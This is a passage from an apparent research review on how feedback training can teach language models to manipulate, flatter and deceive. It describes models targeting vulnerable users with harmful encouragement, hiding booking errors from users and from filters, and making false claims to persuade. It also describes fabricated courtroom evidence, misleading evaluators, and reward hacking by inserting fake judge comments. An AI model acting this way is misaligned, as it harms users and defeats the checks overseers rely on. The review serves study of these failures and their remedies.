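3. They made the thumbs-up answers more likely and the thumbs-down answers less likely, using a relative of direct preference optimization that doesn't need paired answers.

The table shows the four kinds of task and the average ratings when every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour.

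| Task | Situation | What the model learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or talk the user out of booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
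| Political questions | The user asks a loaded question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Lying about a booking would fool nearly any user, because users can't see the error message. The lie has shared appeal, like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object. In therapy talk, however, many real users would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to take heroin, so the researchers used this task to study what happens when users disagree about what deserves a thumbs-up.

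### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whom the paper calls "gameable", approved when the model encouraged their harmful behaviour. The others approved of compassionate advice that helped them stop. Every prompt included a memory section with the user's background and character traits. The traits suggested that vulnerable users depended on the chatbot's advice and that the others made their own decisions.

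Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to treat them differently from other users. In one test, the researchers gave it two descriptions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The descriptions differed only in his character traits. When Mateo was willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model offered to help him do so. When he believed the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

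After this training, the average rating that vulnerable users gave the model had risen from 4.3 to 6.5, and the average from other users had risen from 6.8 to 7.1. The model could not have pleased both groups so well by behaving the same way with everyone. A model trained only on vulnerable users got 8.6 from them but 1.4 from the others.

The model trained with 2% vulnerable users achieved about half the possible gain in those users' ratings. But it treated them almost as badly, by the researchers' measure of harm, as models trained with a larger share of vulnerable users. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests this is because the number of conversations with vulnerable users probably matters, rather than their share of the total. In a million conversations, 2% would be 20,000 examples.

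The clue did not have to describe a weakness. In further experiments, half the users were vulnerable, and in one of these the only clue to which users were vulnerable was their favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the traits described gullibility.

The researchers also removed the memory section. When the opening messages differed only subtly, the model had trouble distinguishing vulnerable users from others after one message but did better after a second exchange. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the user's reply. In these harder tests, about 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. The model had learned to target vulnerable users but identified them imperfectly, so it also gave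 harmful advice to some of the others.

### A large gain inside a small average

The ratings from these experiments can be used to calculate how much the average rating would change if a chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in vulnerable users. Suppose it first gives everyone appropriate advice. The 98% of users who want such advice rate it 7.14 on average, and the 2% who are vulnerable rate it 4.30, so the overall average is 7.08. If the chatbot then encourages harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users, their average rating doubles to 8.61, but the overall average rises by only 0.09 points, to 7.17.

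If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer comparing the two chatbots would need about 8,400 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, the harmful chatbot would look better, because its rating is higher.

Reading conversations would reveal more, but only if the sample included vulnerable users. A random sample of 100 therapy conversations has a 13% chance of including none. If only one in a hundred of the chatbot's conversations resembles therapy, a random sample of 100 from all its traffic has a 98% chance of missing these vulnerable users.

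### Benchmarks and attempted remedies

Standard tests also missed the behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave the model two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and higher scores are worse on all three. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, slightly better than the 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 it had scored before training. The test prompts contained no sign of a vulnerable user, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour.

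Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, with one sycophancy score falling to 0.06, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Some versions reduced the harm, but none worked well on every task.

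In therapy conversations, the filter caught most harmful exchanges, and eventually nearly all of them, yet the model still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers' explanation is that some of the remaining answers were slightly more encouraging than others and got higher ratings. Training then made the model more encouraging than anything in the data it had learned from.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to hide errors and discourage users from booking, which was harder to detect. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model didn't mention the error. It said that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter often missed this tactic, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the errors and that hiding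 them was deceptive.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers prompted the model to reason in writing before answering, it occasionally described exploiting the user's weaknesses, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was in the user's interest.

### Simulated users and explicit clues

These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers told the simulated users what to approve of and made the booking tool fail every time. They did not test real people, which would have been expensive and, for these subjects, ethically difficult. They argue that the 2% result makes it less important whether the average simulated user is realistic, since a small minority is enough.

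The 2% result also depended on an unusually clear clue, and the example above can show how much that matters. Encouraging harmful behaviour gains 4.31 points with a vulnerable user and loses 5.72 with anyone else. It raises the expected rating only if the probability p that the user is vulnerable satisfies

p × 4.31 > (1 − p) × 5.72

which means p must be above 57%. If half of all users are vulnerable, a clue needs to be only 1.3 times as common among them as among others to pass this threshold. If 2% are vulnerable, it must be 65 times as common. An explicit note about someone's character might be that informative, but a turn of phrase in one message probably isn't. The researchers tested subtle clues only with half the users vulnerable, so those results may not hold at 2%.

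But weak clues can add up. If six independent clues are each twice as common among vulnerable users as among other users, all six together are 64 times as common. A long conversation history could easily contain that many.

Withholding such information protects users only from tactics that depend on knowing who they are. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll points out that developers can't hide weaknesses common to everyone, because the model learns about them from the feedback.

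### Agreeing with a stated opinion

In the most common form of tailoring, a user states an opinion in the prompt and the model agrees with it. This requires no memory or character traits. If that user also rates the answer, the prompt contains the rater's own opinion.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which models often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" That study and a 2022 one by Perez and colleagues also provided some evidence that training on human feedback contributed to this sycophancy. Llama 3 8B was already strongly sycophantic before Williams and colleagues trained it. Its accuracy on quiz questions fell by 28 percentage points when the user doubted the correct answer, and rose by 7 points when the user suggested it.

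Rating data show a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. The table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user and how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

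| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two collections and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because the user is often right. But when users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a personal conflict, Chatbot Arena voters still chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 23.4 percentage points. Community Alignment raters chose the less agreeable answer more often in these cases, by 2.3 points. The collections contain different prompts and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

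Raters preferred agreement more strongly when a user showed signs of not wanting to be contradicted. In a separate test, 14 models agreed inappropriately an average of 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training amplifies a small preference for agreement by training a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge instead of human ratings. Some versions of the judge rewarded a quality such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others rewarded its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the resulting models grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to almost 3 points after 1,000. The researchers chose 20 qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, whereas randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement in some cases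 and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that training can amplify such a preference, but it doesn't measure how much this happens in commercial models.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, since withdrawn, made a widely used product more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

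The update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It published no measurements of each change's effect, so the contribution of user feedback is unknown.

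Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user response. That response was weak evidence of safety, because training had rewarded the model for pleasing users.

Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the model singled out a vulnerable minority. A general tendency to agree and flatter would explain the behavior OpenAI described. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalization so that users could control how ChatGPT behaved.

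### What memory adds

Information from past conversations can make a model more sycophantic without further training. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who made 90 queries each on average. The researchers asked five models for personal advice with and without this context, and measured how often the answers found no fault with the user. A memory profile summarizing the student's conversations increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

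Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with the individual user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when the researchers gave it an artificial conversation that did not come from a user. The political explanations are better evidence of tailoring, because students felt these reflected their own views more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views from their conversations.

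Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two effects in a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, each suited to a particular user, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a short profile of that user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different user made almost no difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone was not the cause.

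The profile had its full effect when it came directly before the message, but it added only 3.9 points when the science conversation came in between. These figures measure how sensitive the models are to a clear profile, and a real memory would often be patchier.

More agreement does not necessarily bring more approval. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a survey they had completed, and the third's had no personal information. The first two groups noticed the personalization, but they neither rated the chatbot as more useful, competent or appropriate nor felt closer to it.

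Memory may have affected people's behavior. Personal disclosures increased by about 0.16 per session without personalization and 0.25 with memory. People whose chatbot had a memory also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a final task, but no more of its impossible ones. These differences could be due to chance, because they came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple tests.

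Akbulut and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or train the chatbot on participants' ratings, so their results don't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded for pleasing people it remembered. But if memory does lead people to reveal more, it gives a model in training more information about the person rating it. This would raise q in the formula for the tailoring gain, the fraction of people's differences in taste that the model can predict.

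### One rule or a model of each person

A model can tailor its answers without learning anything about particular people. Suppose one user supports a new road and another opposes it, and each tells the model their opinion and asks whether the road should be built. The supporter prefers "yes" and the opponent prefers "no", but both prefer the answer that agrees with them. A model trained on their pooled ratings can therefore learn to agree with whatever opinion the user states in the prompt.

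A model can learn such a rule from little data. If the more agreeable answer wins 59% of comparisons, about 240 comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from a coin toss, no matter who made them. Learning separately whether each of 1,000 people likes agreement would take about 240,000. The rule also works on people who took no part in the training. Memory can make it more effective by revealing opinions that the user hasn't stated, even if the model never learns what that person tends to reward.

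Learning what a particular type of person rewards is different from learning what people reward in general, and the experiments by Williams and colleagues include examples of both. When every therapy user rewarded encouragement, the model seems to have learned something close to a general rule. Its average rating on political questions, which it had not been trained on, rose from 6.8 to 9.6, as high as that of a model trained on them. When only 2% of therapy users rewarded encouragement, its rating on political questions was 6.6, almost unchanged. It had learned to encourage the users whose profiles marked them as vulnerable but had not become more agreeable in general.

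## Persuasion that works on most raters

A model that knows nothing about its rater can still win approval by being right more often or by learning what convinces nearly everyone. Several research teams have optimized models for persuasion or approval and then checked their answers for accuracy, which gives some evidence about which of the two this training produces.

### Training a model to persuade

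*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that measured both tailored and untailored persuasion. In total, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

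The persuasion training had four steps.

1. The researchers collected conversations in which models tried to persuade people, and recorded how far each person's opinion moved.
2. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This is supervised fine-tuning, the same method as the first step of RLHF.
3. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
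4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

The last step is best-of-n selection, which here selects for opinion change instead of approval. It worked much better than imitation, which added 0.26 points, possibly by chance. The table compares the reward model with two other ways of making models more persuasive.

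| Change | Effect without it, in points | Points added | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, two open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Giving the model personal information | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. In a preprint of the same paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), the reward model raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, a gain of about 50%.

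The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included them, or gave them to the reward model. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age and political party. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64, or about 3 to 8% of the unpersonalized effect). Most earlier trials of tailored messages were too small to detect a gain as small as the average.

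The headline figures overstate training's advantage over personalization because they compare the largest gain from training with the average gain from personalization. In commercial models, the reward model increased persuasion only slightly more than personal information did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because these models' replies varied less, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

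The unpersonalized conversations also allowed some tailoring. The persuading model and the reward model could both read what the participant had written and respond to a worry about cost or an objection on principle. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the gain from adding background information, and the total gain from adapting to a person could be larger.

Still, an instruction that was the same for everyone increased persuasiveness five times as much as personal information did. Telling the model to use facts and evidence also worked better than the psychological strategies. Moral reframing, which appeals to the audience's own values, was less persuasive than the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can".

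### More claims and more errors

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with an additional 0.30 points of opinion change. The researchers used a language model with web search to grade the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

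The most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using the reward model with the Llama models reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

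Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalization. This combination would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

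The errors do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. False claims were apparently about as persuasive as true ones. If so, a reward for changing opinions does not favour false claims, but it also does not discourage a model from making them when it runs out of true ones.

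These experiments cannot show whether people ended up closer to the truth, because there is no set of correct answers to check political positions against. They also rewarded opinion change, whereas RLHF rewards approval of an answer.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice in writing. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

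For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people checking programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

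The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Each group judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

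Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
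| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The models had no information about the evaluators, so their persuasion relied on what appeals to raters in general. What the model learned from Chatbot Arena votes also worked on the freelancers, who were a different group. On the reading task, the model learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming task, it learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

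### Questions the model could not answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with vulnerable users, and all three accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object to this particular evidence.

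In the reading task, the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

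A simple formula shows why this matters. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that raters accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Training can raise approval by increasing any of the three. If the model can't find out the right answer, c stays near 50% on a question with two options, and only more convincing arguments can raise approval. The original reading experiment therefore could not show that training favors persuasion over accuracy, because the model could do little to improve its accuracy.

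Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, which represents ordinary human preferences. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

They also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full passages explain most of the improvement, while the newer model or the new prompts stopped the decline.

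In their reply, Wen and colleagues say they limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. They add that training software commonly shortens long texts, and that they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. The first point is a good defence of giving the reward model no access to the passage, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally treat as a bug.

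Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions and did not ask people to judge the results. The retrained model was still wrong on about 30% of questions, and nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, and nobody has repeated that experiment without these limits. The human judgements still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, whose wrong answers people did accept more often.

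### A juror who trusts the prosecutor

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment based on records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence, which contained all the facts it needed. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror and could not see the list. The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small amount for using the right format.

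Training made both prosecutors more persuasive. Before training, a stubborn juror who started at 10% ended at an average of 59% with the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and 47% with the 8-billion-parameter one. After 100 training steps, both brought the juror to 96%. Over those steps, the number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited an invented surveillance video from the pub where the men had met.

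The juror had little chance of objecting. It had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true. It couldn't see the list, so accepting the video was the correct response to its instructions, although a human juror would at least have wondered about the date.

The models may have learned what works on this juror rather than on jurors in general. Wei and colleagues tried one other juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when they compared ways of reducing the misconduct. They describe the trends as similar, which suggests the behaviour was not specific to one juror, but they do not state how much of the persuasive gain carried over. The trained models also fabricated more on tasks they had not trained on, such as selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice. All the listeners were language models, so it is unknown how well these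 tactics would work on people.

Part of the problem was that the models became worse at recognizing invented claims as training went on, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Wei and colleagues therefore trained them to detect fabrications as well, and they became almost perfect at it. But the models still used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before, because the reward for convincing the juror had not changed.

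### When preference training added nothing

Optimizing a model for persuasion does not always make it persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested each stage of training separately on 835 Americans. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Last, they trained it with a close relative of direct preference optimization, using pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers' opinions much more than the other.

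Each participant read texts on ten political questions, all from the same source, which was one version of the model, GPT-4 or a neutral source. The models' texts were all personalized, so the experiment does not test the effect of personalization. The average change in opinion was 0.103 scale points after the conspiracy training, 0.178 after fine-tuning on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after preference training. This last step added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

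With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.24 standard deviations. The fine-tuning step had added 0.30, so preference training could have added about four-fifths as much without the experiment detecting it. Dalmiere and colleagues note that their result does not establish that the two versions are equally persuasive.

The result seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found no gain from fine-tuning and a clear gain from a reward model. But Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same arguments they had used for fine-tuning, so the model had little new to learn in the last step. In the larger study, the reward model chose among new replies in every conversation, so it could find a persuasive reply that nobody had written before. This also gives such a system more opportunity to exploit what its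 judges fail to notice.

GPT-4 moved opinions no more than the neutral text did, although it was persuasive in other experiments. This is another reason to treat a single null result from this study as weak evidence.

### Letting someone argue back

Persuasion can also favour the truth. A lawyer with a strong case has an easier job than one with a weak case, provided that the other side can reply. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by having two models argue for different answers while a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, a model has the best chance of winning when it argues for the right answer.

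Experiments in 2024 gave this idea partial support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the main results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. When Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. But another 2024 study found that when debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

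Later experiments have found that debate can help human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the share of people choosing the right one rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

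Carro and colleagues use the single adviser to represent ordinary RLHF, in which nobody argues against the answer. Debate did better, but 57.6% is still a low score on a question with two options. The percentages would fit a group of about 90 people, too few for that score to be clearly better than guessing. Debate did not reliably help language models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance.

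None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using difficult mathematics problems and an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the model in training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the effects of training.

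When the model had no opponent, its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and accepted more. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, as in standard RLHF, made the problem worse, because the judge often chose between them for reasons other than correctness.

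In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with an answer checker instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Some of the stability may have come from other differences in training, because the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. These differences would not easily explain the higher peak accuracy.

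The critic could also win by misleading the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply reduced the damage. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end with the players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them.

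Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate about code and logic puzzles helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they held, which is some evidence that honesty also helps a debater. That advantage could shrink if training rewards a model for winning from either side.

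### What the rater can check

The approval formula helps explain why these experiments came out differently. If the share of right answers rises by 10 percentage points, approval rises by 10 × (t − f) points, where t and f are again the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accept. If raters accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, approval rises by only 3 points. If they can check the answers, and still accept 80% of right ones but just 10% of wrong ones, it rises by 7 points.

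Training can also weaken the model's incentive to be accurate. If the model learns to make wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 70% of them instead of 50%, the same improvement in accuracy is worth only 1 point. The critic in the mathematics experiment counteracted this effect by showing the judge where a solution went wrong.

The Old Bailey experiment is the clearest example of how much a judgment depends on what the judge can see. Wei and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B both as the juror and as the auditor who counted the fabrications. The juror, which did not have the evidence list, judged guilt almost certain after hearing invented evidence. The same model could identify the fabrications when it had the list as auditor. In a check on 30 trials, the auditor's verdicts on misconduct agreed with those of human reviewers 95% of the time.

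The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward for each kind of misconduct the auditor found. After 200 training steps, misconduct had fallen by more than half. The models still became more persuasive, but the juror's change in belief grew by only 26 to 27%, far less than without the penalty. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove than coercive language, so the prosecutor was still dishonest at times, even though the auditor had the full record.

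Raters need enough time to use the evidence they are given. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. A passage that long takes about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, but the evaluators had only three minutes. They could look up a quotation, but they had to take much of the argument on trust. An answer with selective quotations could therefore fool even careful evaluators.

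A rater can also have all the evidence but lack the skill to judge it. The mathematics judge could read every line of a solution, yet it accepted more and more wrong solutions until a critic pointed out the errors. In mathematics, a critic can point to a particular step for the judge to recheck. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value, where there is no agreed answer to check against.

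## Choosing and using a pool of raters

Training can fit a model to its raters' tastes even if the model has no information about who they are. Suppose a developer hires only young engineers, and they like short answers with a touch of sarcasm. Training on their pooled ratings rewards short, sarcastic answers, and the model then gives them to everyone, including a retired teacher asking about her pension. These answers suit the raters better than they suit the public, even though the model doesn't tailor them to individual users.

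### How much of the gain reaches other people

The earlier split of an answer's score into a shared part a(i) and a group part b(i, g) gives the size of this mismatch. If a pool contains K groups of equal size, its average score for answer i is

pooled score = a(i) + [b(i, 1) + … + b(i, K)] / K

The group parts are independent, so averaging divides their variance by K, and the pooled score has variance S + H/K. Choosing the best of n answers by this score raises the pool's own approval by m(n)·√(S + H/K). A group outside the pool has only a(i) in common with it, so its approval rises by m(n)·S/√(S + H/K). Dividing the outside group's gain by the pool's gain gives

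share of the gain that carries over = S / (S + H/K) = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

| Groups in the pool | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 91% |

Each extra group helps less than the one before. At ρ = 0.5, going from one group to four adds 30 percentage points to the share, going from four to ten adds 11, and all further groups could add only 9. The share overstates what outsiders lose, because a uniform pool's own gain is unusually large. Outsiders' gain, as a fraction of what a pool of very many groups would give them, is the square root of the share. At ρ = 0.5, that is 71% with one group and 89% with four.

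K is the number of groups with different tastes, not the number of raters. Suppose 60% of the variance in scores is shared by everyone, 20% is shared within a group and 20% is individual. With 40 raters from one group, 74.5% of the gain carries over to other groups. Using 4,000 raters from that group raises this only to 75.0%, while spreading 40 raters over eight groups raises it to 95%.

Groups also rarely do equal amounts of work. If group g does a fraction w(g) of the work, the sum of the squared fractions replaces 1/K in the formula. In a pool of ten groups where one does 80% of the work and the other nine split the rest equally, 61% of the gain carries over at ρ = 0.5, compared with 91% if all ten did equal amounts.

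Adding more groups of raters doesn't remove errors that all raters make, because those errors are in a(i). Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though the company had told them that lying isn't helpful. Raters in any country would make the same mistake if they didn't click on the links. Working conditions may also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift with the rater's state during the work. A diverse pool would not cancel such shifts if every group worked under the same conditions.

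### Who the raters have been

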